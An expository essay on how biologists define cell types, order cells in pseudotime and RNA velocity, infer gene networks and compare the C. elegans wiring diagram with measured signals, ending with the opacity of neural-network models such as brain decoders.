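The 5,322 clusters average about 760 cells each, and only 117 of them contain non-neuronal cells. The first pass gave 5,283 clusters. The team then removed "noise" clusters, most of them made of debris or of pairs of cells captured together, refined the rest, and added 1,687 cell nuclei to supplement midbrain and hindbrain types that had too few cells in the first measurement. Other reasonable choices would have given a different number of clusters.

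Yao and colleagues tested the classification by hiding a fifth of the cells at a time and predicting their labels from the rest, using 8,460 marker genes. The predicted label matched the original for 98 per cent of cells in the median subclass and 87 per cent in the median cluster. This shows that the labels can be recovered from gene activity, but it is weak evidence that the boundaries exist, because the marker genes were the ones that already distinguished the clusters. If someone cut a single bell-shaped population down the middle, a program could still put nearly every hidden cell on the correct side of the cut.

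The cells' locations are better evidence. The team also measured 500 genes in about 4.3 million cells still in place in slices of another mouse's brain, matched each cell to a cluster, and found that types with distinct gene activity tend to occupy distinct places. The clustering algorithm did not use those positions, but the team considered them when it adjusted a small fraction of the groups by hand.

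### Groups where there are none

k-means returns k groups from any data, including a uniform smear. The graph methods are free to return one group but often don't. DenAdel and colleagues simulated cells of a single type and ran the Louvain algorithm in Seurat with its default resolution of 0.8, which gave four clusters. Sant, Mucke and Corces (2024), in *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, ran 15 methods on 25 simulated data sets that each contained one population. Only three methods consistently avoided splitting it, and five of the others cannot return a single group at all.

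Marker genes usually make a false cluster look real, because the analyst tests them on the same cells that were sorted by those genes. Suppose that the activity of one gene varies along a bell curve across 1,000 cells of one type, and that an algorithm splits the cells at the average. The means of the two halves then differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and a t-test gives a value of about 42, where anything above 2 normally counts as significant. The test only confirms a difference that the split created. Biologists call this circular testing, or double dipping.

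Real clusterings use thousands of genes, so the effect extends to every gene that helped to separate the clusters and every gene correlated with those. Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ClusterDE*, simulated a single type of T cell, divided the cells into two clusters with Seurat, and tested for marker genes with a target false discovery rate (the expected share of false markers among those reported) of 5 per cent. The actual rate was 100 per cent with all five statistical tests they tried. This figure overstates the problem, because when there are no real markers, a single false one makes the share 100 per cent. But on five real cell lines, each grown as a pure population, the same procedure reported thousands of markers, in many cases more than half of all genes.

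Setting aside some cells for the test does not help, because the analyst must also assign those cells to clusters by their gene activity, which divides them in the same way again.

### Tests for whether a cluster is real

Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2023), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, build a significance test into the clustering. At each proposed split, their method estimates how often a single population with realistic random variation would divide as cleanly, and it keeps the split only if this would be rare. The test also works on clusters from any other algorithm. In atlases of the human lung and mouse cerebellum, they found several cases where the published clusters were too fine, and they recovered cell types that experiments had already confirmed.

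Other methods add a negative control. DenAdel and colleagues pair each gene with a fake one that has similar overall activity but no connection to any cell type. If the real genes distinguish two clusters no better than the fake ones do, the program starts again with fewer clusters. Song and colleagues' method, ClusterDE, builds a fake data set with one population but the same average, variance and correlations between genes as the real data. The fake data go through the same clustering and testing, and a gene counts as a marker only if it scores sufficiently higher in the real data than in the fake. In the T-cell simulation, ClusterDE kept the rate of false markers under 5 per cent with three of the five tests, but the rate was 28 and 16 per cent with the other two. On the pure cell lines, it reported no markers in 22 of 25 attempts.

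These corrections can also produce too few groups. Grabski and colleagues' method was one of the three that never split a single population in Sant's simulations, but it merged some distinct populations in the more complicated simulations. When DenAdel and colleagues ran it on 20 mouse tissues, it found only one group in each of three: the aorta, the pancreas and one set of brain cells.

A method's score depends heavily on which grouping is treated as correct. DenAdel and colleagues compared three methods with the cell types that curators had assigned by hand, using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. In limb muscle, which has six curated types, their own method found six clusters and scored 0.97. The method of Grabski and colleagues found eight and scored 0.74, and Sant's CHOIR found 16 and scored 0.40. But Sant and colleagues warn that scoring against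 published labels favours methods similar to those that produced the labels. On a mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, whose identities do not come from clustering, CHOIR was the only one of six methods tested that separated all 190. Each team found its own method best on its own test. CHOIR's ten extra clusters in muscle could be noise or subtypes that the curators missed.

Song and colleagues treat each cell line as uniform, so they count any marker found within it as false. But Sant and colleagues found two clusters in each of two lines, one from a melanoma and one from a breast cancer, and these clusters reappeared in larger, independent data sets. In each line, one cluster contained dividing cells and the other contained cells that were not dividing. The clusters are real, but they aren't cell types, since a cell can pass from one to the other. *Practical bioinformatics pipelines for single-cell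 RNA-seq data analysis* points out that clusters may be different types or different states of one type, and no significance test on RNA counts can distinguish the two.

A significant result rules out one uniform population, but it doesn't show a gap between groups of cells, because a gradual sequence of cells isn't uniform either.

### Neurons without clear boundaries

Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, checked types defined by RNA against properties not used to define them. In slices of mouse brain, they inserted a fine glass pipette into single neurons, recorded how each one fired when they passed current into it, filled it with dye to show its shape, and drew out its RNA. They assigned 1,227 neurons to 77 of the 90 neuronal types then recognised in the motor cortex.

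With few exceptions, neurons from different broad families differed in firing and shape, but types within a family blended into one another. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, pairs with more similar gene activity also tended to have more similar electrical properties, with a correlation of 0.60. In one family of excitatory neurons, gene activity changed smoothly with depth below the brain's surface, so cells from the top of one layer resembled those from the bottom of the layer above.

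Variation within types is better evidence of continuity than the correlation, which would not show it alone. Related species of bird also resemble one another, and they are still separate species. Neurons of the type Vip Mybpc1_2 vary in how strongly their voltage rebounds after an inhibitory current, and the ones with a weak rebound sit next to a neighbouring type whose rebound is also weak. Some types, including the chandelier cells, did look uniform. Scala and colleagues admit that the difficulty of the technique may account for some of the variation, and measurement noise can blur a real boundary. They still suggest that the "tree" of cortical cell types resembles a banana tree, with a few large leaves, more than an olive tree with many small ones, and that a complete inventory of types may be unattainable if types are not discrete like the chemical elements. Two leaders of the whole-brain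 atlas, Zizhen Yao and Hongkui Zeng, co-wrote the paper.

### Kleinberg's theorem

When the data have no clear gaps, there may be no neutral way to find the best grouping. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that no grouping method can meet three modest conditions at once. First, changing the unit of distance, say from inches to centimetres, should not change the groups. Second, every possible grouping should be the result for some set of distances. Third, if cells in the same group move closer together and cells in different groups move further apart, the groups should stay the same.

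The proof starts from the second condition, which implies that some set of distances makes the method put all the cells in one group. The third condition implies that shrinking any of those distances still leaves the cells in one group. The first condition lets us shrink all the distances in any other set by the same factor, until each is smaller than the smallest distance in the original set, without changing the grouping. The method must therefore always return one group, which contradicts the second condition.

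Every real clustering method fails at least one condition. k-means fails the second, because it returns only groupings with k groups. People criticise two-dimensional maps more than clustering, but de Bodt and colleagues, citing Kleinberg, point out that clustering also rests on subjective choices and can distort data more than a map does, since it reduces each cell to a label with no position.

Kleinberg's theorem is weaker than its reputation suggests, because its third condition is not obviously desirable. Suppose each half of a group contracts to a tight knot while the distance between the knots barely changes. Most people would now see two groups, but the condition requires that they still count as one. The theorem shows that someone has to decide what a good group is, which biologists can do for biological reasons. It does not show that all groupings are equally good.

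Grobecker, Sakoparnig and van Nimwegen (2024), in *Identifying cell states in single-cell RNA-seq data at statistically maximal resolution*, argue that the usual methods of grouping cells involve so many layers of adjustment, and so many settings, that the resulting clusters have no concrete physical meaning. They instead group cells only when the differences between them are no larger than measurement noise would produce. This definition is clear, but it depends partly on the measurement. With a chemistry that captured more of each cell's RNA, some cells that now look identical would turn out to differ, and the number of states would rise without any change in the cells.

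### Natural kinds or useful conventions

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind if its boundaries exist in nature rather than being chosen by the person classifying, and if learning about some members tells us about the rest. Gold is the usual example. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, no atom is partly gold, and the number of protons explains gold's chemistry.

Cells in transition are hard to fit into such strict kinds. A precursor in the bone marrow turns into a B cell over days, as some genes become active and others inactive, and there is no obvious moment at which it becomes one. B cells permanently cut and rejoin their antibody genes, so a biologist could count a cell as a B cell once it has a working, rejoined gene. Most types have no such landmark; a liver cell and a neuron, for example, have practically the same DNA but use it differently.

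The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser idea of a kind, which suits biology better. On his view, the members of a kind share many properties, none of them strictly required, because some mechanism keeps those properties together. In cells, the likely mechanism is a set of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, which keep one another active along with the genes typical of the type. Yao and colleagues found that transcription factors were best at sorting out the relations between clusters across the whole brain, which fits this view, though it is also only a pattern in RNA. A cell in transition is not yet held in place by such a mechanism and need not belong to any kind. This suggests an experiment in which researchers disturb a cell slightly, for example by briefly raising one transcription factor, and see whether it returns to its earlier state. A cell of a settled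 type should return, while a cell in transition may not. Clustering cannot replace this experiment, because each cell is measured once and destroyed.

On the rival view, types are conventions, and biologists draw the lines between them where it suits their purposes. Bioconductor's *Chapter 5 Clustering*, part of a guide to widely used free software, comes close to this view. It compares clustering to a microscope, with the resolution as the zoom, and describes the question of the "true" number of clusters as usually meaningless. Transitional cells are not a problem on this view, because the user can put the line wherever it helps. It is harder to explain why some types predict so many properties that nobody used to define them, as the families of neurons predicted firing and shape.

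A defender of conventions can partly answer this by pointing out that arbitrary lines across a gradient also predict things. If you divide people into tall and short at any height, the labels will predict weight. But a convention cannot explain a gap, where there are no cells in between. Scala and colleagues found gaps between most families and few within them. For the motor cortex, at least, it seems right to treat the families as kinds in Boyd's sense and many of the finer types as conventions. One exception is the type Sst Pvalb Calb2, which lies between two families in its RNA, shape and firing.

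When researchers compare healthy and diseased tissue, it matters whether two cell types are separated by a gap or by a line drawn across a gradient. If there is a gap, a fall in the number of one type probably means that its cells died or failed to form. If the line crosses a gradient, a slight shift in every cell's gene activity would carry some cells over it, which would look like the loss of one type and the growth of the other.

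## Trajectories and networks

An ordering describes gradually changing cells better than a set of types does, because clustering assigns each intermediate cell to one type or another. Biologists usually build both orderings of cells and networks of genes from the same table of RNA counts, which doesn't record when changes happened or which genes regulate which. An ordering can still seem closer to a mechanism than a set of types does, because development is a sequence of events. A network seems closer still, because its links look like the arrows in a textbook diagram.

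### Pseudotime

Sequencing destroys each cell, so nobody can measure the same cell twice. But cells in a tissue mature at different times, so one sample of bone marrow contains stem cells, mature cells and cells at every stage between, much as one photograph of a forest contains seedlings and old trees.

To put the cells in order, a program links each one to its nearest neighbours. The biologist names a starting cell, or root, such as a stem cell. The program then measures how far every other cell lies from the root along the links and rescales the distances to run from 0 to 1. A cell's rescaled distance is its pseudotime. Where the links fork, many programs also sort the cells into branches. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* (2026) warns that the result depends on the choice of root, on how densely the sample covers each stage, and on how the program models the shape of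 the data.

Pseudotime measures change in gene activity, not hours. Suppose a gene switches on and its RNA rises from 0 towards a final level of 1, closing half the remaining gap every four hours. A cell is at 0.5 after four hours, 0.75 after eight and 0.875 after twelve. Pseudotime puts the cells in the right order, but the first four hours take up half the scale and the third four hours an eighth. In *RNA velocity unraveled*, Gorin, Fang and colleagues (2022) contrast pseudotime with process time, the physical time that governs the cell's chemistry. They knew of no ordering method that modelled the random production and breakdown of individual molecules in process time.

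### One snapshot, several histories

Weinreb, Wolock and colleagues (2018), in *Fundamental limits on dynamic inference from single-cell snapshots*, worked out what one sample cannot reveal even with perfect measurements. They start from a bookkeeping equation:

∂c/∂t = −∇·(cv) + Rc

Here c is the density of cells at a point in the space of gene activity, and v is the average velocity at which cells there are changing. R is the rate at which cells appear at that point by dividing or arriving, minus the rate at which they disappear by dying or leaving. Biologists can estimate c from the sample and want to find v, but they don't know R.

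A tissue whose make-up stays constant might have 100 cells at stage A, 200 at stage B and 100 at stage C. Ten cells an hour might enter at A and leave at C, spending 10, 20 and 10 hours at the three stages. They might instead enter at C and leave at A. Or the cells at B might be stem cells that add 20 new cells an hour, half of which mature to stage A and half to stage C. All three histories give the same counts, and a program would draw the same line through the cells.

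Weinreb and colleagues describe three more ambiguities. Ten cells an hour moving forward look the same as 110 moving forward and 100 moving back, although an individual cell's future is much less certain in the second case. Cells that go round a cycle in one direction can produce the same density as cells that fluctuate with no direction. And cells with identical RNA may have different fates because they differ in something the machine did not measure, such as how their DNA is packed or where they were in the tissue. Many mechanisms can produce the same dynamics, and many dynamics can produce the same sample, so Weinreb and colleagues call it "doubly impossible to rigorously infer mechanisms from snapshots of cells".

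They think that a biologist who states some assumptions can still make useful predictions. Their algorithm, population balance analysis, assumes no hidden properties and no cycles, and the user has to supply the rates of entry and exit and the amount of randomness. They applied it to 3,803 blood-forming cells from mouse bone marrow and compared the fates it predicted with laboratory tests of 12 cell populations. The correlation was 0.91, excluding one population for which newer experiments support the algorithm's prediction. This is a success, but the snapshot alone did not supply the cells' history, since the entry and exit rates and the limits on the randomness came from earlier literature.

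Some of the ambiguity can be removed by an experiment that Weinreb describes in *Inference of high-dimensional dynamics/Single-cell lineage tracing*. Researchers put DNA barcodes into cells so that all the descendants of one cell carry the same code. They can then see which early states led to which mature types, instead of inferring this from resemblance.

### RNA velocity

RNA velocity infers the direction of change from the snapshot itself. A cell first copies a gene into unspliced RNA and then cuts out stretches called introns, which leaves spliced RNA. Sequencing can often distinguish the two. If a cell has an unusually large amount of unspliced RNA for a gene, the amount of spliced RNA for that gene is about to rise.

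The basic model has two equations for each gene. With u for the amount of unspliced RNA and s for the amount of spliced RNA,

du/dt = α(t) − βu

ds/dt = βu − γs

where α is the rate at which the cell makes new RNA, β the rate of splicing and γ the rate at which spliced RNA breaks down. The velocity is ds/dt, or βu − γs. Suppose β is 1 per hour and γ is 0.25 per hour. A cell with 20 spliced copies and 10 unspliced ones has a velocity of 10 − 5, so it is gaining five spliced copies an hour. A cell with 20 spliced copies and only two unspliced ones is losing three an hour. Pseudotime based on spliced RNA would put the two cells in the same place.

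RNA velocity reflects a causal relation as well as a pattern in the data, because unspliced RNA turns into spliced RNA. But that relation concerns how a cell processes RNA, so the velocity may show that gene B's expression is rising without showing what is causing the rise.

To use the equations, a program has to estimate the rates. The first widely used package, velocyto, estimates only the ratio γ/β. At equilibrium, a gene's u/s equals γ/β, so velocyto fits a line through the cells with the most and the least RNA, which it assumes are at equilibrium. With the rates above, the true ratio is 0.25. But if a gene made five copies an hour and the process lasted only two hours, the most advanced cells would have about 4.3 unspliced and 4.7 spliced copies, a ratio of 0.91. The program would treat these cells as steady even though they were gaining three spliced copies an hour. A later package,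 scVelo, drops the equilibrium assumption and fits the whole curve.

Gorin and colleagues found trouble with most of the other assumptions, too:

- The model has one unspliced and one spliced form, but an average human transcript has four to seven introns, and most genes have several finished forms.
- It lets each gene switch on once and off once, with constant splicing and breakdown rates along the whole path. Gorin and colleagues see no reason to expect this of thousands of genes.
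- It treats RNA as a smooth quantity, whereas mammalian cells make RNA in bursts and have only a few copies of most kinds.
- The programs fit each gene separately, so the same cell can be early in the process according to one gene and late according to another.

Before fitting, the programs also average each cell with its neighbours to smooth out noise. When Gorin and colleagues varied the number of neighbours, the estimated γ/β changed too, and no number was clearly right. The original velocyto paper had used anywhere from 5 to 550 neighbours.

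The last step is to draw the velocities as arrows on a two-dimensional map. Gorin and colleagues tested this on data from the human embryonic forebrain, where stem-like cells called radial glia turn into neurons. The Jaccard distance between a cell's 150 neighbours on the map and its 150 original neighbours was 70 to 75 per cent, which means only about 60 to 70 were the same. The program uses the neighbours on the map to decide where each arrow points. Keeping only the sign of each velocity gave almost the same arrows, and a simulation with no underlying dynamics also produced arrows that seemed meaningful.

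With scVelo, the arrows for the forebrain data ran backwards, from neurons to radial glia. Biologists could spot the mistake because they already knew that radial glia give rise to neurons, but the same mistake would look just as convincing in a tissue nobody had studied.

Gorin and colleagues would keep the idea but replace the smoothing with a model of the random production and loss of individual molecules, so that the noise provides evidence about the rates. Their simulations show that the idea recovers the main features of a path under the best conditions, and in the forebrain the estimated share of cells in which a gene's expression was rising was much steadier than the estimated rates. *Inferring gene regulation dynamics from static snapshots of gene expression variability* (2021) gives some theoretical support for extracting dynamics from a snapshot, provided that the measured molecules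 respond on different timescales to what drives them. Its example uses pairs of fluorescent proteins that mature at different speeds, and unspliced and spliced RNA also respond on different timescales.

### Is the order safer than the position?

The example of the gene whose remaining gap halves every four hours supports Lawrence and colleagues' suggestion that biologists rely on the order of cells along a path, not their exact positions. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that order, as long as the scale isn't folded.

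A simulation by Weinreb and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They sampled 200 cells from a simulated population that splits into two fates, and gave their algorithm the correct rates of entry, exit and randomness. The algorithm recovered both the order of the cells and their probable fates with correlations above 0.96. When the rates were wrong by up to a factor of five, the correlation for order stayed above 0.93, but the correlation for fates fell as low as 0.77. Rough estimates of where cells enter and leave were therefore enough to order the cells, but not to predict their fates reliably.

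The order is still only as good as the assumption that the cells follow one process. In a second simulation, cells cycled for a while before settling into one of two fates. The algorithm badly underestimated how long cells cycled, and it could not tell which fate a cycling cell would take. Choosing the wrong root can also reverse the whole sequence. *Trajectory inference from single-cell genomics data with a process time model* (2025) reports an even simpler failure, in a simulation of four unconnected groups of cells. Slingshot, a standard ordering program, drew a path through the groups anyway, and a companion program then picked out genes that changed along it. The same circularity produces false marker genes after clustering.

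Newer methods don't necessarily establish the direction of a trajectory. In *LAIOR*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to give each cell a pseudotime between 0 and 1. They tested LAIOR on 118 data sets with 22 measures of success covering clustering, the fidelity of maps and the continuity of the arrangement, but a perfectly smooth path can still run in the wrong direction.

If the order is right, it limits the possible mechanisms, because a gene that becomes active only late in the path cannot have started an early change. But many genes become active early, and the order does not show which of them matters. *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming* says that paths inferred from snapshots do not establish which cells descend from which or predict how cells will respond to interventions.

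### From co-variation to a network

In a gene regulatory network, a link from A to B means that gene A's product acts on gene B. Programs usually infer these links from genes whose activity varies together across cells. GRNBoost2, a common choice, learns to predict each gene's activity from the activity of its possible regulators. It scores each regulator by how much it improves the prediction, and the highest-scoring pairs become links.

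The score of such a link does not show whether A raises or lowers B, because a gene that reliably shuts B off predicts it as well as one that turns it on. The score measures how well A predicts B, not how many extra copies of B each copy of A causes. The link also does not record timing, or whether A acts on B only when a third protein is present or only in one of the cell types in the sample. *Gene Regulatory Network Inference from Single-Cell Data Using Multivariate Information Measures* (2017) adds that such data do not capture fast fluctuations, and that genes with a shared regulator will often be linked to each other.

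Indirect effects are especially hard to remove. Suppose that A drives B, B drives C, and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. Then A and C have a correlation of 0.64 even though A never acts on C. A statistician can correct for B, and the partial correlation between A and C is then

(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

as it should be. Now suppose that measurement noise in B is as large as the real variation in B, which is not unusual for single cells. The measured correlations of B with A and C drop to 0.57, the correction removes only part of the link, and the partial correlation comes out at 0.47. The program would draw a direct link from A to C that does not exist.

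### Scores against chance

*Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data* (Pratapa, Jalihal and colleagues, 2020) tested the leading methods in a framework called BEELINE. The test data came from experiments and from cells simulated using invented networks and published models of real ones. Accuracy was moderate, and higher for the invented networks than for the published models. Methods that did not need cells in pseudotime order were generally more accurate, which is disappointing because the order was supposed to help find the direction of the links.

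The correct network is hard to establish for experimental data. *PSGRN* (2026) describes three kinds of source for BEELINE's reference networks for real cells. Some record where regulatory proteins attach to DNA in the same or a similar cell type, some pool such records from many cell types, and some list functional interactions that may not involve switching genes on. A protein can attach near a gene without affecting it, so a method could score well by finding links that regulate nothing. It could also lose points for finding a real link that nobody had recorded.

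Silencing genes should help, because it shows which way an effect runs. Sprengel and Velten (2026), in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, compared six methods, several of which use such experiments. In their easiest test, they simulated networks of 10 genes with about five links, silenced every gene in turn, and added no measurement noise. They scored each method by

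F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

where P is the share of predicted links that are real and R the share of real links that the method found. The score runs from 0 to 1 and counts false links more heavily than missed ones. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the formula for comparison.

| Method | How it works | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Neural network trained on simulated causal systems | 0.92 |
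| DCDI | Fits a causal model without feedback loops | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Average change in each gene after silencing another | 0.80 |
| GIES | Searches step by step for the best causal graph | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | Co-variation; makes no special use of silencing | 0.53 |
| Every real link, drawn in both directions | | 0.56 |
| Every possible link | | 0.07 |

All five methods did far better than calling every possible link real. GRNBoost2's score is close to what a method would get if it found all the right pairs of genes but couldn't tell which gene acts on the other, and Sprengel and Velten report that it tends to reverse links. So in this ideal setting, co-variation was good at finding pairs, but determining the direction of each link required interventions.

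With 40 genes and 40 links, GIES's score fell to 0.30, still above the 0.03 it would get by calling every possible link real. DCDI failed to finish within 48 hours with more than 50 genes, and a human cell has about 20,000. Sprengel and Velten then turned to melanoma cells in which other researchers had disabled 248 genes, one per cell, with an average of 160 usable cells per gene. No one knows the true network in these cells, so they checked the predictions against curated databases and against the changes that followed disabling each gene. They judged the results unreliable and blamed noise and the difficulty of scaling up.

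An earlier benchmark, CausalBench, gave a similar result using over 200,000 measurements of perturbed cells from two human cell lines. According to *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration* (2026), methods that used the interventions did not clearly outperform methods that ignored them. Sprengel and Velten add that simpler methods devised for the benchmark did better than the established causal methods, and that Mean Difference was among the best.

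Mean Difference is barely a network method, because it lists the genes whose expression changed when someone silenced A, whether A acts on them directly or through other genes. One of CausalBench's measures gives a method a higher score when the genes it links to A change more, so the measure can reward indirect links as well. A list like Mean Difference's may be all a biologist needs to predict what will happen when a drug blocks A, but it is only a starting point for learning how A has its effect.

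### The worm's wiring and its signals

Nobody has a complete, trusted network of a human cell's genes, so it is hard to say what such a network would explain. The worm *C. elegans* is easier to test this on. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each one by name and have mapped the contacts between them with electron microscopes. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) suggested that such a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

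Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between neurons, which the wiring diagram does not show. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, then stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others in the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 per cent, were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity.

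Pairs of neurons in direct contact were more likely to be functionally connected. But many such pairs showed no effect, and some pairs responded strongly although the wiring predicted almost no response. Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network, setting each connection's strength from the number of contacts and its sign from gene activity. The predictions had an R² below 0 against the measured responses, so they were worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements, with the wiring fixed, improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

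Some of the missing signals are carried by neuropeptides, small proteins that drift from one neuron to others it does not touch. When Randi and colleagues stimulated a neuron called RID, three kinds of neuron that have no direct contact with it responded. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or vanished. The mutants also matched the wiring diagram better than normal worms did, though still not well. The sign of a connection, excitatory or inhibitory, can also be misleading. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but a neuropeptide makes its overall effect excitatory.

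Part of the disagreement may come from the simulation, which had to assume how fast neurons respond. The experiment also has weaknesses, because the worms were immobilised and their engineered genes make them sluggish. The measured map still predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the contact counts or the simulation did.

Later work supplies what the wiring diagram lacks or tries to work around it. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) gives a draft map of the wireless signals, based on which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. This network is dense and decentralised, and biologists had hardly studied some of its most connected neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) simulates activity on the physical wiring and finds communities of neurons that differ from the six in Randi's measured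 signals, though the two studies don't cover exactly the same neurons. The paper lists wireless signalling among the things its simulation lacks. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a small core of neurons that control movement and compares the simulated effects of stimulating each one with Randi's map. Without stimulation, the simulated network settled with the neurons for forward movement more active than those for reversing, a bias that another group had also found.

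### Does a bare network explain?

The philosophers Arnon Levy and William Bechtel hold that a biologist can explain a system by its organisation alone, leaving out what the parts are made of. Carl Craver denies that structure by itself shows a mechanism. He judges networks by the test that he and Kaplan set for other models, so a network's points and links must match real parts and causes.

A pattern of three genes that recurs in bacteria, the feed-forward loop, supports both of them to some extent. X acts on Y, and both X and Y act on Z. Suppose that Z switches on only when X is present and Y has built up past half its maximum. If Y approaches its maximum with a time constant τ, then Z starts after a delay of

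τ ln 2 ≈ 0.69τ

or about 42 minutes when τ is an hour. A signal that lasts half an hour has no effect on Z, while a longer one does, so the loop filters out brief disturbances. The reasoning never mentions which proteins X and Y are, and it applies to any system with this organisation. Someone who grasps it can also foresee what will happen if Y builds up more slowly. Levy and Bechtel are right about cases like this one.

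But the three arrows alone don't give this result. If Y represses Z instead, Z starts at once and stops after 42 minutes, which makes a pulse. If either X or Y is enough to activate Z, Z starts at once and stays on for 42 minutes after X has gone. The bare graph is identical in all three cases. Explaining the behaviour also requires the sign of each link, the rule for combining the links and the timing, which methods such as GRNBoost2 leave out.

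The worm is a harder case for Levy and Bechtel, because its diagram shows real physical contacts. Azulay, Itskovits and Zaslaver (2016), in *The C. elegans Connectome Consists of Homogenous Circuits with Defined Functional Roles*, simplified it into groups of neurons that share many partners. They call the resulting modular picture "intuitive to understand". In their simulations, groups near the senses amplified signals and held them briefly, while groups of motor neurons fired together. This explanation is attractive and may be true, but the roles come from simulated signals. After Randi's results, it seems wiser to treat them as hypotheses that someone could test by stimulating those neurons.

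Craver's requirement fits these cases better. A network inferred from co-variation might meet it, but checking requires intervening on the genes. Each of the worm's two maps meets half of the requirement. The wiring diagram shows real parts and contacts but not which contacts matter. Randi's map shows real effects but not the routes they take, so although stimulating RID showed that it drives other neurons, experiments with mutant worms were needed to show how.

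## Accurate models that people cannot read: brain decoders and AlphaFold

Maps, categories and networks of genes are easy to read but leave out much of what cells do. Neural networks trained to make predictions often have the opposite problem. They are accurate, but nobody can tell what they compute by looking at their weights, the thousands or millions of numbers that training adjusts. Philosophers largely agree on this but disagree about whether relying on such models leaves scientists understanding their subject less. They have debated this in detail for brain decoders, programs that work out an intended movement from the activity of neurons. A related question is whether AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has learned the physics of folding. It is accurate for most single proteins, but tests published since 2024 suggest that it relies heavily on patterns in known proteins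 and has learned the physics only partly, if at all.

### Two things nobody may know about a network

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the steps that matter for trusting the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given their nature. For example, if a weather simulation takes 10^15 arithmetical steps, a person checking one step a second would need about 30 million years.

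The number of steps is only part of what makes neural networks hard to understand. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, who point out that researchers know a network's complete wiring and entire training history but still have no meaningful understanding of how it works.

A scientist may not know what a trained network computes, for example how a faster-firing neuron changes the movement a decoder predicts. She may also not know how training led to that computation rather than another. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) surveys several versions of this distinction. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) calls the two conditions prediction opacity and learning opacity, and concentrates on learning opacity because philosophers have studied it much less.

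The training rule itself is simple. At each step, a program changes each weight w to

w − ε ∂L/∂w

where L is the network's error on the training examples, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and ε sets the size of the step. But the slope ∂L/∂w depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. Stein and Raidl argue that this feedback makes training hard to analyse, and that training is also sensitive to the starting weights and to the data. In one experiment they cite, a network learned its task when engineers drew its starting weights from one bell curve and failed to learn it when they used a bell curve of a different width. In another, an invisible change to a single training image reversed the network's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

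Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce it in networks of the usual kind might be unrealistic. This goes further than their argument supports. Anatomists worked out how the heart pumps long before anyone knew how an embryo builds one, and we may likewise be able to find out what a trained network computes without retracing its training. But learning opacity still matters to anyone who hopes to learn about the brain from a network. If two training runs produce networks that predict equally well but compute different functions, at most one can match the function that the neurons compute, and their accuracy won't show which, if either, does.

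An opaque model can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, whose radio dishes sample the sky so sparsely that many different images of a black hole fit the same data. They think astronomers may use opaque programs to reconstruct the images, provided that other methods supply independent checks. Users of a brain decoder can make a similar check by seeing whether the cursor goes where they intended. That is enough to trust the device, but it doesn't show how the brain represents movement.

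### Reading movement from the motor cortex

Surgeons can implant electrodes in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement, to record individual neurons. A decoder then turns the recordings into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades researchers could decode movement with a very simple method, the population vector algorithm, which Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published in 1986.

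The algorithm assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the intended movement points that way. If θ is the intended direction and θᵢ is the preferred direction of neuron i, its firing rate should be

rᵢ = bᵢ + kᵢ cos(θ − θᵢ)

where bᵢ is the neuron's baseline rate and kᵢ is how strongly direction affects it. To decode a movement, the program draws an arrow cᵢ of length 1 in each neuron's preferred direction, scales it by how far the neuron is above or below its baseline, and adds up the arrows:

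P = Σᵢ [(rᵢ − bᵢ) / kᵢ] cᵢ

The sum P points in the predicted direction. Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and someone intends to move to the right at 30° above the horizontal. The scaled rates are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The arrows add up to 1.73 to the right and 1 upwards, so P points 30° above the horizontal.

Chirimuuta points out that the method wrongly assumes that typical neurons in the motor cortex follow the cosine rule and that their preferred directions are evenly spread. If the four-neuron example had two neurons each for right and left but one each for up and down, the arrows would add up to 3.46 to the right and 1 upwards, giving a direction of 16° instead of 30°. In practice this bias does little harm when the decoder moves a cursor in real time, presumably because the user sees the cursor going astray and corrects for it.

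The algorithm is also very intelligible in de Regt's sense. If the neuron that prefers down fires fast and the one that prefers left fires moderately, anyone can see that the cursor will go down and slightly left.

Recordings from neurons are noisy, so a cursor that obeys each moment's sum will jitter. The Kalman filter, which Wu and colleagues brought into this research in 2006, combines the neural signal with an expectation based on the movement so far. For a single speed it amounts to

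v = v₀ + K(v₁ − v₀)

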